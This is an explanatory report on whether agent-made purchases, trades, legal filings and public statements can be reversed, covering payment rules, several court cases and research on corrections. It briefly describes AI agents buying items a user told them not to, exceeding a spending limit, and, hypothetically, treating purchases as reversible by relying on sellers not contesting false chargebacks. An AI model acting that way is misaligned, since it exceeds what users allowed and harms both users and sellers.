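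A business gets less protection in the US. Regulation E doesn't cover company accounts, and under the Uniform Commercial Code a company is generally bound by a payment order if its bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. Pellow is better off because it is a very small British business. Under British rules, a payment is authorised if the payer consented in the way it had agreed with its bank, and the bank usually bears the loss from an unauthorised payment unless the payer was fraudulent or grossly negligent. It is harder to say whether a general consent to let the agent shop covers one bad purchase. The Treasury asked in July whether the rules on consent and liability needed to change for agents. Its consultation closed on 6 October, and it had published no response by mid-November.

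A customer whose bank won't pay can seek compensation from the company that provides the agent. Goodwin expects the serious disputes here, because no statute covers how an agent should handle details nobody mentioned. Its example is an agent that books a connecting flight meeting every stated preference but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The passenger could reasonably argue that an instruction to book a flight includes being able to make the connection, but it is less clear that she could afford to pursue the claim. Participants at the bankers' symposium doubted that many consumers would pursue small claims, since providers' terms usually require arbitration and rule out class actions. They also couldn't say whether an AI agent owes its user the loyalty and care that the law requires of a human agent.

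### What the card networks have added

Visa released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). The October edition of Visa's rules has a section on companies that run paying agents. According to Chargeflow, that section makes the cardholder responsible for anything the company's agent does. It also requires the company to verify the cardholder's identity and get consent before storing a card or acting on payment instructions. Each instruction has an expiry date, and the agent may use only criteria that the cardholder has set. The order confirmation must stay available for at least 120 days.

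Visa's rule may not defeat the Ohio customer's first complaint, even though it makes her responsible for the payment. As Benton explains, a bank can't use an agreement to increase a consumer's liability beyond Regulation E's limits. If a court or the bureau decided that an overspending agent's payments were unauthorised, those limits would apply despite Visa's rule, so the rule matters most while that question is undecided.

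Visa's section also does not change the dispute procedure. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, found no dispute reason code specific to agents in either Visa's or Mastercard's public guides. A customer whose agent misunderstood her therefore has to file under a code for fraud, wrong goods or a cancelled order, and the bank judges her evidence against a category that doesn't fit her complaint.

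Mastercard's Agent Pay programme registers agents and gives them tokens, which are substitute card numbers that limit where and how an agent can pay. Its published principles require a clear record of what the user wanted, secure credentials and an agent that others can verify. The principles don't specify who pays when a registered agent buys the wrong thing.

American Express went further in 2026, promising to cover cardholders for errors by AI agents registered with it. It issues many of its own cards as well as running the network, so it can make this promise without first getting thousands of banks to agree. A covered customer can recover the $640 even if Regulation Z gives her no claim and Pellow did nothing wrong. An error still has to be distinguishable from a disappointing choice. Spending $640 against a $200 limit is plainly an error, but buying a $190 dinner set that the customer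 finds ugly is not.

Telling the two apart requires records, which Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) creates in the form of "mandates." A checkout mandate records what the user or agent agreed to buy, and a payment mandate records permission to pay for it. Each is cryptographically signed, so a bank can later check who signed it and whether anyone has altered it. If the Ohio customer signed a mandate with a $200 limit, the records would show that the agent exceeded it. A payment service that checked the mandate before paying could refuse the $640 payment.

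The records are less helpful if they don't include the user's limit. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer has a record of the order from the user's account, the payment service has a record of the charge, and the agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy. All three records are accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. The agent could place the order because, weeks earlier, the user had given it general permission to use the account, and the retailer never saw the new restriction.

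In the article, Aashis Luitel proposes translating each request into limits that other companies can enforce and having the user approve that translation before the agent starts. A bill introduced in the US Senate in July would require some agents to keep real-time records, but it wouldn't expressly require companies to link their records into one chain. Even a perfect chain wouldn't resolve some disputes, such as whether four side plates and a gravy boat count as a dinner set when the mandate is for "a dinner set under $200".

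Having the person approve each purchase is simpler. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and for now its users must confirm every payment with a face scan or similar check. With that check, the customer in Ohio would have seen the $640 payment before it went through. If she had approved it, she would have found it nearly impossible to claim afterwards that she hadn't authorised it.

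### Wrong goods and second thoughts

If a seller sends bowls instead of plates, it makes little difference whether the customer or her AI agent placed the order. Regulation Z lets a credit card customer dispute a charge for goods that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. Regulation E has no equivalent for debit cards, but the card networks' own rules allow chargebacks on both credit and debit cards for missing, counterfeit or misdescribed goods.

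The agent's mistake is harder to fit under this rule. Pellow delivered the $640 set that the agent ordered, on time and unbroken. The customer didn't want that set, but "as agreed" refers to her agreement with Pellow, not to what she told the agent. The rule also doesn't cover complaints about the quality of goods she has accepted.

Goodwin still expects customers to try, and to report purchases they simply regret as failed deliveries. Some will succeed, because a small seller may find it cheaper to lose $640 than to assemble the evidence. An agent that treated purchases as reversible for this reason would be relying on Pellow not to contest the claim.

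Regret alone isn't grounds for a chargeback. An American who buys something online has no general right to return it, so whether they can depends on the shop's policy. One item can be refundable for 30 days while another at the same price is a final sale, and an agent that compared only prices would miss the difference. Goodwin recommends that agents read the terms and alert users to bad ones before buying.

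Under EU law, a consumer who buys at a distance can withdraw from the contract within 14 days without giving a reason. The period starts on delivery for goods and when the parties make the contract for services. The seller must return the price and the cost of standard delivery, although the buyer usually pays to send the goods back. If the seller never told the buyer about the right, the period lasts another 12 months. Britain has kept essentially the same rules.

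The exceptions cover much of what people might ask an agent to buy. Consumers have no right to withdraw from buying a made-to-order table, fresh food, or a hotel room, hire car or concert ticket for a particular date. The rule also excludes most passenger transport, so if an agent books travel and a hotel in Lisbon for the wrong weekend, the consumer probably can't withdraw from either purchase. Businesses don't have the right, so the 14-day period doesn't apply when Pellow's agent orders ten times too much clay.

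For a download or stream, the right to cancel ends once the supply begins, if the consumer expressly agreed to an immediate start and acknowledged losing the right. Shops typically collect the agreement and acknowledgement with a tick box. An agent could tick the box at checkout and make a cancellable purchase final. It is unclear whether the agent's tick counts as the consumer's express consent. Participants at the bankers' symposium raised the same problem about American laws that require a consumer to receive disclosures or give consent.

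Agents might also make withdrawing easier. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* notes that revised EU rules require sellers to let consumers withdraw through an online button, which member states had to write into national law by December 2025. But the button is designed for people, and an agent that can't read the page could miss the withdrawal deadline. According to *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*, the law professor Christoph Busch argues for standard software interfaces that would let agents cancel and withdraw as well as buy.

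The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It is not yet law, as the European Parliament and the Council still have to take positions, and it would apply only 12 months after entering into force (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Article 26 covers agents that make contracts for consumers. According to Chargeflow, consumers could require the agent to get their confirmation for every purchase, for some purchases (such as those above a certain price), or for none. Whichever they chose, a provider with a financial interest in a purchase would have to disclose that interest and get the consumer's confirmation.

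Article 26 would preserve consumers' existing rights, including the 14-day withdrawal period, even when an agent buys on its own. It wouldn't create a new right to cancel purchases an agent makes by mistake, and it leaves the validity of contracts to national law. It also excludes financial services. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) reserve judgement on whether the proposal would adequately protect people who use AI agents.

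### Quoine v B2C2: algorithmic trades at 250 times the market price

Professional traders can't rely on consumer rights or chargebacks, so if their software makes a terrible trade, they can turn only to the market's rules and ordinary contract law. Singapore's Court of Appeal decided the leading case, *Quoine v B2C2*, in 2020.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update the software that supplied most of the exchange's prices. Almost no orders for the cryptocurrency ether remained. Quoine's system then calculated that two customers who had borrowed to trade no longer had enough collateral, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

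The best price was about 10 bitcoin per ether, some 250 times the market price of about 0.04. B2C2's program offered ether at that price as a fallback when it had too few orders to calculate one. B2C2 sold 309 ether for roughly 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades. Quoine's chief technology officer noticed the next day, and the company reversed the trades.

Quoine controlled the database, so reversing the trades was technically as easy as Bithumb's correction of its customers' balances. But under Quoine's terms, a filled order was irreversible. The month before the trades, Quoine had posted a document on its website reserving the power to cancel trades made at aberrant prices, but it hadn't given customers proper notice, so the document wasn't part of the contract. The courts held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by reversing the trades.

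Quoine's main defence was mistake. At common law in Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other knew it. Equity, a separate body of judge-made rules, can make a contract voidable if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Either rule, if it had applied, would have undone the sales that produced the balances.

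The judges rejected Quoine's defence of mistake by four to one. The contracts of sale were between B2C2 and the two borrowing customers, so Quoine had to show that those customers were mistaken. They had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly and wouldn't trade for them at such prices. The majority held that this was a mistake about the circumstances in which the trades would happen, not about a term of the trades.

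The judges also had to decide what B2C2 knew, although no human at B2C2 was aware of the trades when they happened. They looked to the programmer's knowledge because B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that it always did what its code prescribed for a given set of inputs. They asked whether he had written it knowing, or with reason to know, that anyone accepting the 10-bitcoin price would have to be mistaken, and whether he meant to profit from that. They considered his knowledge from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. The courts accepted that he had set the price mainly to protect B2C2 when market data failed, and that he had considered that someone might one day trade at it but hadn't set it to exploit a mistake.

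Lord Mance, a former British Supreme Court judge sitting in Singapore, dissented. He thought the court should have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning about the trades. In his view, such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, so Mance would have let the reversal stand. His test is attractive for trades as lopsided as these, but under it nobody in a fast market could be sure that a trade was final until a human had looked at it.

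Even B2C2's victory didn't restore its position exactly. Bitcoin had more than tripled in price by the time of the first judgment in 2019, and the trial judge refused to order Quoine to hand over the coins because of the hardship that would cause. He awarded damages instead, for a court to assess later.

The majority's approach is awkward to apply to a language model. The programmer in *Quoine* had chosen the number 10, but if a user tells an AI agent to "sell some ether when the price looks good", nobody chooses a price beforehand, and the same instruction can produce different trades on different days. A court could look at what the user or the developer knew, or perhaps at the agent's log. If the log contained a note that the buyer had apparently typed the decimal point in the wrong place, a judge might well hesitate to let the user keep the profit.

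Stock exchanges avoid much of this difficulty by writing cancellation rules in advance. After the American "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those just before the fall, without investigating what any programmer had known. But such rules protect only against extreme prices. In August 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, bought and sold shares in about 150 companies for 45 minutes. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only the six stocks whose prices had moved by at least 30%. Knight had to honour the rest, and lost more than $460 million.

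## Can a document filed with a court, tax authority or regulator be taken back?

A document filed with a public body can affect people who have never heard of the filer, because lenders, buyers and future spouses rely on public records. The law therefore limits what a filer can undo. "Taking back" a filing can mean withdrawing the document, amending it, having it removed from the public record, or having its legal effect cancelled.

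### Four ways to undo a filing

Suppose Pellow's agent intends to close a dormant subsidiary but mistakenly applies to have Pellow itself struck off the company register. The registrar has to publish a notice and wait at least two months before dissolving the company, and the directors can withdraw the application at any time before the dissolution. Once Pellow is dissolved, its bank balance belongs to the Crown, and someone has to ask a court to restore the company. If the court agrees, the law treats Pellow as if it had never been dissolved, but its customers may have found another supplier by then.

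An amendment corrects what a document states, usually without changing its effect. In *Charles Labeja v The Estate of Shatochina Raisa Labeja & Anor*, decided by Judge Farquhar (2026), a man asked an English court to set aside his 2014 divorce. The final decree gave the wrong date for his marriage and the wrong name for his former wife. A translator had apparently copied the date from their son's birth certificate. The man argued that the decree must therefore concern some other marriage. Farquhar found that it plainly concerned the couple's only marriage, corrected both errors and refused to cancel the divorce. The man had to pay £33,750 towards the other side's costs.

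Removing a document from the public record hides it but doesn't undo its legal effect. A company director can apply to have their home address removed from a filing on the public register, but the appointment recorded in that filing still stands. Removal also doesn't reach people who have already read the entry. Companies House, the British company register, soon corrected an entry that wrongly showed the engineering firm Taylor and Sons in liquidation, but the firm collapsed anyway.

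### Williams v Williams

In England, a court first makes a conditional order confirming that the applicant is entitled to a divorce. At least six weeks later, the applicant can ask for the final order that ends the marriage. Nearly everyone applies through an online portal run by HM Courts and Tribunals Service. According to the barrister Elizabeth Wark, staff process final orders administratively and have almost no discretion to refuse one.

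On 3 October 2023, an employee of the law firm Vardags, meaning to apply for another client's final divorce order, opened Mrs Williams's file by mistake and applied for hers. The employee applied at 5.14 pm, and the court's online portal granted the order at 5.35 pm (McFarlane, 2024, *Williams v Williams*). Mrs Williams had been married for 22 years and had asked for a divorce that January, but she and her husband were still in court over money, and she hadn't told her solicitors to finalise the divorce. The date of a divorce can affect a spouse's inheritance, tax and bargaining position, and Mr Williams was worried about his will and his taxes.

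The solicitors noticed two days later. On 6 October they asked the court to set the order aside, but they didn't tell the husband until 11 October. A deputy district judge dealt with the request on paper. His order of 17 October was garbled and left out the words that would have set the divorce aside. The wife's solicitors found it on the portal on 9 November and said the couple were still married. The husband disagreed, and for months he didn't know whether he was.

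McFarlane, the head of the family courts, heard the case in March 2024. The wife's barrister offered him four routes:

- **Case management power.** Under the family court rules, a power to make an order includes a power to vary or revoke it. The barrister relied on an earlier decision suggesting that a court could use a similar power to correct a genuine error if someone came back promptly.
- **Inherent jurisdiction.** The High Court has some powers that don't come from any written rule. McFarlane himself had accepted in 2020 that it could use them to correct a wrong marriage date on a decree.
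- **Appeal.** A higher court could overturn the final order.
- **The slip rule.** A court may correct an accidental slip or omission in its own order at any time.

The barrister also argued that the deputy judge's order had already solved the problem. He said a court could surely undo a divorce if a husband had forced his wife at gunpoint to apply for it on the portal, so it should also be able to undo one that the wife had never authorised.

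The husband's barrister replied that all four routes were procedures for changing orders, and that having a procedure wasn't a reason to change this one. He argued that a court could set aside a final divorce order only if it was void or voidable. He accepted that fraud or duress might be different, but said nobody had deceived or threatened anyone here. The wife was entitled to a divorce, and solicitors acting for her had properly applied for it. He knew of no reported case in which a court had set aside a final order when the procedure had been followed correctly, and the wife's barrister couldn't name one either. He said her remedy, if she had one, was to sue her solicitors for negligence.

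He also had a letter of 26 October in which the wife's solicitors said that they had "no interest in pursuing that application at the moment" and that the divorce would almost certainly stand. That was hard to reconcile with a claim to have acted promptly.

McFarlane ruled for the husband on 10 April 2024. He cancelled the deputy judge's order because nobody had given the husband formal notice. The slip rule didn't apply, because the solicitors had made the mistake and the court had granted exactly what they requested. The general powers might allow a court to alter an order, but they didn't settle whether the law allowed it to undo a divorce. An appeal would also have been difficult, because a statute generally stops people from appealing against a final order if they could have appealed against the conditional one.

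McFarlane's main reason came from *Shahzad v Mazher*, a 2020 Court of Appeal decision that bound him. A divorce changes a couple's status for everybody, including tax authorities and anyone who might marry either spouse. If a court set a final order aside, any later marriage by either spouse would be void. A final order made by a competent court under the correct procedure should therefore stand. It was enough that someone might have relied on this particular divorce, so McFarlane didn't need to find that anyone had.

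The wife's barrister argued last that the order was voidable because the wife had never consented to it. McFarlane disagreed, because her solicitors were generally authorised to act for her and the court was therefore entitled to accept their application as hers. Even if the order had been voidable, he would have refused to set it aside, because the public interest in certainty far outweighed the solicitors' mistake.

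This seems harsh for an error that the solicitors caught in two days. A short period for correcting obvious mistakes would reduce public certainty only slightly, particularly if neither person could remarry during it. But English law has no such period, and McFarlane was unwilling to add what the husband's barrister called a third stage to divorce.

His reasoning about authority matters for AI agents. If a person gives an agent her login and general permission to handle her case, a court would probably have as much reason to accept the agent's filings as it had to accept the solicitors'. If the agent misunderstood an instruction, that would remain a private matter between her and the agent.

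### Why the confirmation screen didn't help

The wife's barrister described the mistake as clicking the wrong button. McFarlane thought this was misleading, because after choosing a case, a solicitor had to pass through several screens that each prominently showed the couple's names. The last screen asked the solicitor to confirm the request.

Vardags' employee presumably saw the words "Williams v Williams" several times. But the employee only had to confirm that the solicitor wanted a final order, and did want one, but for a different client. Citibank's employee had clicked past a warning for much the same reason.

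Wark suggests that the portal could text or email the client and ask her to confirm the details from her own device, or that two people at the firm could have to approve each application. She compares the second option to hospitals where two nurses check a dangerous drug against the prescription. Messaging the client looks like the better idea. A colleague could easily share the first person's mistaken belief, as Citibank's approvers did, whereas Mrs Williams would have known that she hadn't asked to be divorced that evening.

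An AI agent could be more reliable than a tired employee at comparing the case number on the screen with the number in the client's instruction and stopping if they differ. This works only if the instruction contains the right number. If the agent found the number itself by searching for the client's surname and chose the wrong case, the numbers would match and the check would miss the error.

### Procedure matters more than what anyone wanted

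In *Shahzad*, the Court of Appeal upheld the decision to cancel a divorce because a court had broken the rules by making the decree final while the wife's application to stop it was still pending. The husband had also lied about when the couple separated, but the Court of Appeal remarked that the appeal might have gone differently if the lie had been the only ground.

In a more recent case, *N v N* (summarised in Campels, 2026), a wife applied to cancel a conditional order by arguing that her marriage had never been valid, although a court had already rejected that argument and called her appeal hopeless. She sent the application to the wrong court, and a judge who hadn't seen it made the divorce final in October 2025. In April 2026 the High Court sent the case back because the judge should have considered the application first.

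The wife in *N v N* got her final order reopened because there had been a breach of procedure, even though her argument was weak. Mrs Williams had a sympathetic story but no such breach, and her order was not reopened. This is a problem for anyone relying on an AI agent, since a competent agent will fill in every field, meet every deadline and attach every document. If it then files in the wrong case, its owner will have no procedural irregularity to complain about.

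### The 79 divorced couples

Sometimes a filing portal accepts an application it should reject. In England, nobody may apply for a divorce until a year after the wedding, which courts have long read to mean a year and a day. HMCTS designed its portal to reject earlier applications, but from April 2022 a fault let people apply on their first anniversary, one day too soon.

*The Lord Chancellor v 79 Divorced Couples* (McFarlane and Roberts, 2024) describes how, in November 2022, a judge spotted a divorce application that had been filed too early. HMCTS repaired the software but didn't look for other cases until a legal adviser found one in April 2024. A full search then turned up 96, and in 79 of them the couple already had a final order. Judges had made conditional orders in all 79, but they were working from lists of several hundred cases and had no time to read each one.

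The Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, asked the High Court to declare that the 79 marriages were over. But a court had held in 1990 that a divorce petition filed within the first year of marriage was void, and another court had followed that decision in 2019. The Financial Remedies Journal's *The Lord Chancellor v 79 Divorced Couples*, written by one of the Lord Chancellor's barristers, describes the official guidance that came next. Under that guidance, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Defective Divorce Petitions/Decrees* (2019), the divorce was null, the petition could not be corrected by amendment, and the court had no discretion to help. If either person had remarried, the new marriage was invalid.

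At least 11 of the 158 people had remarried by 2024, and others had given notice that they intended to. Courts had made 17 final orders dividing the couples' money and property. If the divorces were void, those 11 people were still married to their former spouses and their new marriages were void too. Any children born since might have an uncertain legal status. Orders to sell a family home or split a pension would have no legal basis. Some people might discover that they were still married to someone who had abused them.

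The judges used these consequences to decide whether the defect made the orders void or voidable. The statute forbids an early application but doesn't specify what happens if a court grants one anyway. Two decisions from Britain's highest court, in 2005 and 2021, required judges to ask what Parliament would have intended when a statute leaves this open. The more trouble it would cause to treat an order as void, the less likely it is that Parliament wanted that result. McFarlane and Roberts found it "inconceivable" that Parliament meant an application one day early to void a completed divorce automatically. They held that the orders were voidable, so every divorce stood for the time being.

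Some people had relied on their divorces by remarrying or selling a house, and the harm that voidness would do to them helped determine the legal category for all 79 couples, including those who had done neither. An agent that looked up the rule in 2023 would have found clear official guidance that such a divorce was void, but that guidance would have misled it about how the court would treat one a year later.

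The judges left the decision on whether to uphold each order to a second stage. They gave everyone affected until the end of January 2025 to object, and planned to make the Lord Chancellor's declarations for every couple if nobody objected. None of the 158 people had opposed them by then.

The problem was easier to fix for couples without final orders. HMCTS stopped their cases, told them to apply again and expedited the new applications on request. Most did reapply, and some had new final orders by December 2024. They lost some months, but there was no question of whether a second marriage was valid. McFarlane and Roberts point out that if HMCTS had searched properly in November 2022, almost none of the 79 cases would have reached a final order.

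A portal's acceptance shows only that a filing passed the software's checks, and this portal's software did one of those checks incorrectly for seven months. An agent therefore shouldn't treat acceptance as proof that a filing is valid.

### Correcting a securities filing

Public companies in the United States file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) through an online system, EDGAR. EDGAR generally publishes a filing soon after accepting it, and the company can't then edit the text. If an agent enters last year's revenue in this year's annual report, the company files an amended report. The original stays on the site, so a reader who follows an old link may still see the wrong figure.

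Some filings can be withdrawn. A company that has filed to register a share offering can ask to withdraw the filing before the registration takes effect, and the request normally succeeds unless the SEC objects within 15 days. Withdrawal stops the offering, but the withdrawn documents and the request remain in the SEC's public files.

The SEC can remove a filing from EDGAR only in limited circumstances. Under a rule adopted in 2021, it can take down, for example, a filing that contains sensitive personal information or one submitted under the wrong company's identifier. Vardags' mistake, a correct request in the wrong file, resembles the second case. The difference in treatment is understandable, because a misfiled report usually just gives readers wrong information, while a final divorce order changes whom two people may marry.

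Removing the report doesn't delete the copies financial data services have already made, or reverse trades by people who read it. In May 2015 someone used EDGAR to publish a fake takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon at nearly three times its share price, and the shares briefly rose by about a fifth. People who bought at the top couldn't get their money back just because the offer was false.

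EDGAR lets companies submit a test filing, which it checks but doesn't publish. An agent could use this to catch a missing form or a badly formatted table, but not a wrong figure, such as last year's revenue entered for this year.

### A tax election that needs permission to revoke

In some filings, the filer chooses between two sets of rules and can't simply choose again. One example is an election under section 83(b) of the US tax code, which start-up employees often make.

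Suppose an engineer receives 100,000 shares worth $1 each and has to give them back if she leaves within four years. Ordinarily, she would pay income tax after four years, on what the shares are worth then. If she makes the election, she pays income tax on $100,000 now, and any later growth is usually taxed as a capital gain when she sells. This can save her a lot of tax if the company succeeds. But if she leaves early and loses the shares, she can't deduct the $100,000 she was taxed on.

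She has 30 days from receiving the shares to make the election, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't extend the deadline. She needs the agency's consent to revoke the election, which it generally gives if she asks within those 30 days. After that, she must show that she was mistaken about a fact of the underlying transaction, and she must ask within 60 days of discovering the mistake. Under the regulations, a mistake about the shares' value doesn't qualify, and neither does a later fall in their value.

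So if her AI agent misreads the share price and files the election on the fifth day, she has 25 days in which a letter will probably fix the error. From the thirty-first day, the error is almost impossible to undo. An election the agent filed because it misunderstood her instructions would probably be just as hard to undo by then, since the agent would have understood the share transaction itself.

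Making the agent wait for approval is sensible here, but as with Pellow's annual return, a slow answer would make the filing late, and she would permanently lose the chance to make the election. A permission rule for this filing therefore needs to set a deadline for the human's answer as well as limit the agent. Ideally, the agent would ask on the first day, when she has time to consult an accountant.

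### Withdrawing a court paper with invented citations

American federal courts give lawyers a formal chance to withdraw a bad filing. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a paper to the court certifies that they have made reasonable inquiries and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their legal claims. An opponent who wants sanctions for a breach must send the lawyer the motion and wait 21 days before filing it. If the lawyer withdraws or corrects the paper in that time, the opponent can't file the motion.

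The 21 days restrict only the opponent. A judge who notices the problem can order the lawyer to explain it, and the rule gives no period for withdrawal in that case. An agent drafting court papers might miss this and treat the 21 days as a guaranteed recovery window.

This question came up in early 2025 in *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a case in the federal court in Wyoming. A family had sued over a fire that they blamed on a hoverboard. Their lawyers filed a motion citing nine cases, eight of which didn't exist. One lawyer, Rudwin Ayala, had used his firm's AI tool to find support for the motion and hadn't checked the results. Two colleagues had allowed their signatures to be added without reading the motion.

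Judge Kelly Rankin ordered the lawyers to explain themselves. They withdrew the motion, paid Walmart's costs of responding to it and admitted what had happened. Rankin gave them credit for this but still fined Ayala $3,000 and removed him from the case, and fined the other two $1,000 each.

Because the lawyers withdrew the motion, the court never ruled on it, and the withdrawal probably made the penalties lighter. But it didn't cancel the breach of Rule 11, which was complete once the lawyers had presented the motion to the court.

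A correction can also make things worse. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance case also decided in 2025, Michael Wilner, a retired judge handling a dispute about evidence, couldn't find two of the authorities cited in a brief and asked the lawyers about them. They sent a new version without those two, but it still contained at least half a dozen other AI-generated errors. Wilner rejected both versions, denied the request the brief supported and ordered the two law firms to pay about $31,100. He wrote that the invented authorities had almost persuaded him before he looked them up. If he had relied on them in an order, withdrawing the brief would not have undone it.

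## What can still be undone after a statement is published?

Pellow could delete its agent's mistaken post about the best-selling range with one click, but people who had read the post wouldn't learn from its deletion that it was wrong. To undo more of the damage, Pellow also had to tell its followers about the mistake, ideally before they acted on it. Deleting a post may not undo its legal effects either. If the agent had promised every follower a free replacement plate, some of them might still have been entitled to one.

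### A forecast that was public for 33 minutes

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which independently assesses the British government's finances, publishes its forecast after the chancellor finishes the Budget speech. On 26 November 2025, its web developer began uploading the files at 11.30 am, about an hour before the speech was due. The OBR's website ran on WordPress, a common publishing program that can hide files until release. According to the BBC (2025), a plug-in had created a public link that bypassed this protection, and nobody had set up the server to block access to stored files.

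The link followed the same pattern as the links to earlier forecasts, so outsiders could guess it. They had tried it 44 times that morning before it worked at 11.35. Reuters sent out the first figures at 11.41. Heavy traffic then delayed staff in removing the document, The Spectator reported. By the time they removed it at 12.08, outsiders had opened it 43 times and a copy had briefly appeared on an internet archive. Members of Parliament were reading it on their phones, and traders were buying and selling government bonds based on the figures before the chancellor stood up.

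Six minutes passed between the first successful request and the first news alert, so even a fast deletion would probably have come too late. A correction wouldn't have helped either, because the forecast was accurate. The OBR had lost control of the timing and couldn't regain it by republishing the forecast after the speech. Its chair, Richard Hughes, resigned on 1 December.

In an earlier leak, someone opened the OBR's March forecast too soon, but the OBR found no evidence that anyone had acted on it. Designers of a permission system can't assume that a leaked secret will go unused, which is a good reason to class the disclosure of secrets as irreversible.

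In November, the developer had only uploaded the OBR's files in preparation, and nobody at the OBR had pressed "publish". An AI agent could make the same mistake by uploading a press release to a company's website before asking permission to publish it. If the permission system treated the upload as a harmless draft, the request for approval would come after the disclosure.

### Taylor and Sons

A false statement can be corrected, but the correction has to reach everyone who might act on the original statement. Companies House failed to reach everyone after it registered a liquidation against the wrong company.

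On 28 January 2009, the High Court ordered the winding-up of Taylor & Son Ltd, a company in Manchester. The order didn't include the company's registration number. On 20 February, an examiner at Companies House searched for the name and registered the order against Taylor & Sons Ltd, an unrelated engineering firm in South Wales. He had 33 years' experience and processed about 200 documents that day. A written policy required him to reject any order without a number, but managers had never told staff clearly that it was mandatory.

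The Official Receiver's office, which handles compulsory liquidations, had already confused the two companies. On the day of the court's order, it telephoned Philip Sebry, the managing director of Taylor & Sons, to tell him that his company was in liquidation. It accepted that this was wrong and agreed to pay the company's legal fees. But it still sent the order to Companies House without the number that would have prevented the same mistake there.

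The company's accountant noticed the false entry on Monday morning. Its solicitor telephoned Companies House, which had removed the order from its online register by 2.39 pm. The register was then correct, after one working day, but the judge in *Sebry v. Companies House & Anr* (Edis, 2015) wrote that this "did not correct the position".

One reason was that many suppliers had heard about the liquidation from people who had seen the entry. They had never looked at the register themselves, so they had no reason to check it for a correction. Companies House had also sent the false entry on Saturday to subscribers of three data feeds, whose customers included large credit-reference agencies. It corrected one feed on 10 March, 17 days later. The other two had no way to change an entry. Nobody told Taylor & Sons about the feeds, so for more than a week the company believed that Companies House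 had fixed the problem.

Taylor & Sons depended on credit. The day before the error, its bank had formally agreed to lend it another £750,000 and told it not to come back for more. Its suppliers had often waited 90 days for payment, but many now wanted everything they were owed at once. One refused to hand over some work gloves until the company had cleared its whole account. The company made about £794,000 in unplanned payments. On 10 March its largest customer, the steelmaker Corus, ended their relationship. Companies House wrote a letter of apology three days later, which Sebry forwarded to Corus with the comment that it was "a bit academic now".

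The company went into administration, a British insolvency procedure, on 9 April. More than 250 people lost their jobs, according to Oxford University Press's *Companies House and the £9m typo*. The company had been solvent enough to borrow in February but had run out of money by April, partly because of the false report that it was insolvent.

Lawyers for Companies House suggested that the company could have emailed a correction to all its suppliers. Nobody at the company thought this would help, because it would have spread the rumour to suppliers who hadn't heard it. Its accountant would have refused to send the email, because suppliers would have asked him whether they would be paid and he couldn't have promised that. Edis thought that a medium-sized company was especially vulnerable, because a multinational's denial would be on the news within minutes and a tiny firm could telephone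 everyone who mattered.

Sebry took over the company's legal claim and reportedly sought £8.8 million. In January 2015, Edis held that the registrar owes a company a duty to take reasonable care not to record a winding-up order against it by mistake. He also found that the error had caused the company to go into administration. He left the amount of damages for a later hearing.

The duty is narrow. It doesn't protect employees who lost their jobs or suppliers who cancelled profitable contracts, and it doesn't require the registrar to check information that other people supply. Olswang's *Registrar of Companies owes duty of care to companies* adds that a less harmful mistake, such as recording the wrong company secretary, might fall outside it. Even for Taylor & Sons, the judgment offered only compensation, and it came almost six years after the collapse, when the company no longer existed.

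### Do corrections change what people believe?

In psychology experiments, corrections have worked better than the fate of Taylor & Sons might suggest. In 2020, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that false information still affected people after a correction, but that the remaining effect was small on average (a correlation of about 0.05, where 1 is a perfect relationship). Corrections worked better if the original source made them, and less well if they came late or if the false claim had been repeated or had come from a credible source.

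The liquidation of Taylor & Sons had all three disadvantages. Pellow was in a better position after its agent's announcement because it could correct the mistake on the same page, in its own name and within the hour. Deleting the post without posting a correction would have wasted that advantage.

Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom in 2020. In 28 experiments, they randomly assigned people to see a false claim, the claim followed by a fact-check, or neither. The fact-checks reduced belief in the claims by an average of 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. Seeing a false claim without a fact-check increased belief by less than 0.07 points.

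The participants in these experiments saw the correction because the researchers showed it to them, but on social media a correction may appear after most readers have seen the post and moved on. In 2025, Isaac Slaughter and colleagues studied about 40,000 posts on X for which users had proposed Community Notes, short corrections that appear under a post. They compared posts that received a note with similar posts that didn't. Once a note appeared, new reposts and likes fell by nearly half, but the reduction over the whole life of a post was only about an eighth, because much of the sharing had already happened.

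Scientific retractions are supposed to be permanent and easy to find, but researchers often overlook them. In 2021, Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider examined 13,252 passages that cited biomedical papers after their retraction, and only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction. Software can miss retractions too. Mike Thelwall and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, assess 217 papers 30 times each. All the papers had been retracted or had attracted other serious concerns, but none of the 6,510 answers mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. That model is now old, and an agent that searches the web would have a better chance of finding a retraction notice, provided it looked for one.

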